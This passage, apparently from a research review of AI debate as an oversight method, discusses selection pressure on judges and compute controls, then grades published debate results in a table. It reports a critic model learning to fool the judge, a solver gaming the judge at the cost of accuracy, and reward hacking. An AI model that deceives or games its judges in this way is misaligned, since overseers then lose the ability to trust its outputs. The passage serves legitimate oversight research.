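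(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's top-rated solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training does. The same method can put pressure on the critic separately.

On a set of programming problems, a solver that selected against the judge alone won more often but became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no further detectable difference. This agrees with the finding that one critique gives most of the benefit, and it raises some doubt about whether the critic needs to be adversarial. The experiment used only 28 questions across three domains, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

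A debate uses more computing power than a single answer, and a model can become more accurate just by thinking for longer. Most debate research doesn't control for this, but Arcadia Alignment did by giving the solver extra thinking equal in length to the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs. Keeping the models fixed is therefore not always enough to isolate the effect of the protocol, because one protocol may let the same model use more computing power.

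### Grading the results

In the grades below, a result passes if the gain is clear when the models and questions stay the same and a simpler use of those models doesn't match it. It partly passes if the gain is real but an important alternative explanation remains, and fails if the gain is missing or comes from the agents' own accuracy. The gains from debate over a hidden text that Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 also pass, although they depend on the judge lacking the text.

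| Result | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A critic helps three judges on code and logic (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*) | Passing | Debate beats both consultancy and the answer alone, though the gain shrinks with a stronger judge |
| A critic helps in mathematics (Elasky and colleagues) | Partly passing | One of the two significant gains over consultancy vanishes when the judge sees only the answer |
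| Debate helps human judges (Carro and colleagues) | Partly passing | The judges' ability can't grow with the models, but the groups are small and there is no double consultancy |
| Debate helps model judges on factual questions (Carro and colleagues) | Failing | Results are mixed, and the one judge tested with both protocols got worse with each |
| Agents resolve their own disagreements (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*) | Failing | The judge accepts nearly every agreed answer, and the better expert alone does slightly better |
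| Debate training reduces reward hacking (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) | Partly passing | The judge and the starting model are the same, but the learning rate is not |
| Debate training of a Qwen model | Partly passing | The solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge |
| A critic protects the judge under selection pressure (Arcadia Alignment) | Partly passing | Debate beats extra thinking in two of three domains, on very few questions |
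| Debate keeps helping people as debaters improve | Untested | The 2026 human experiments used only one debater |
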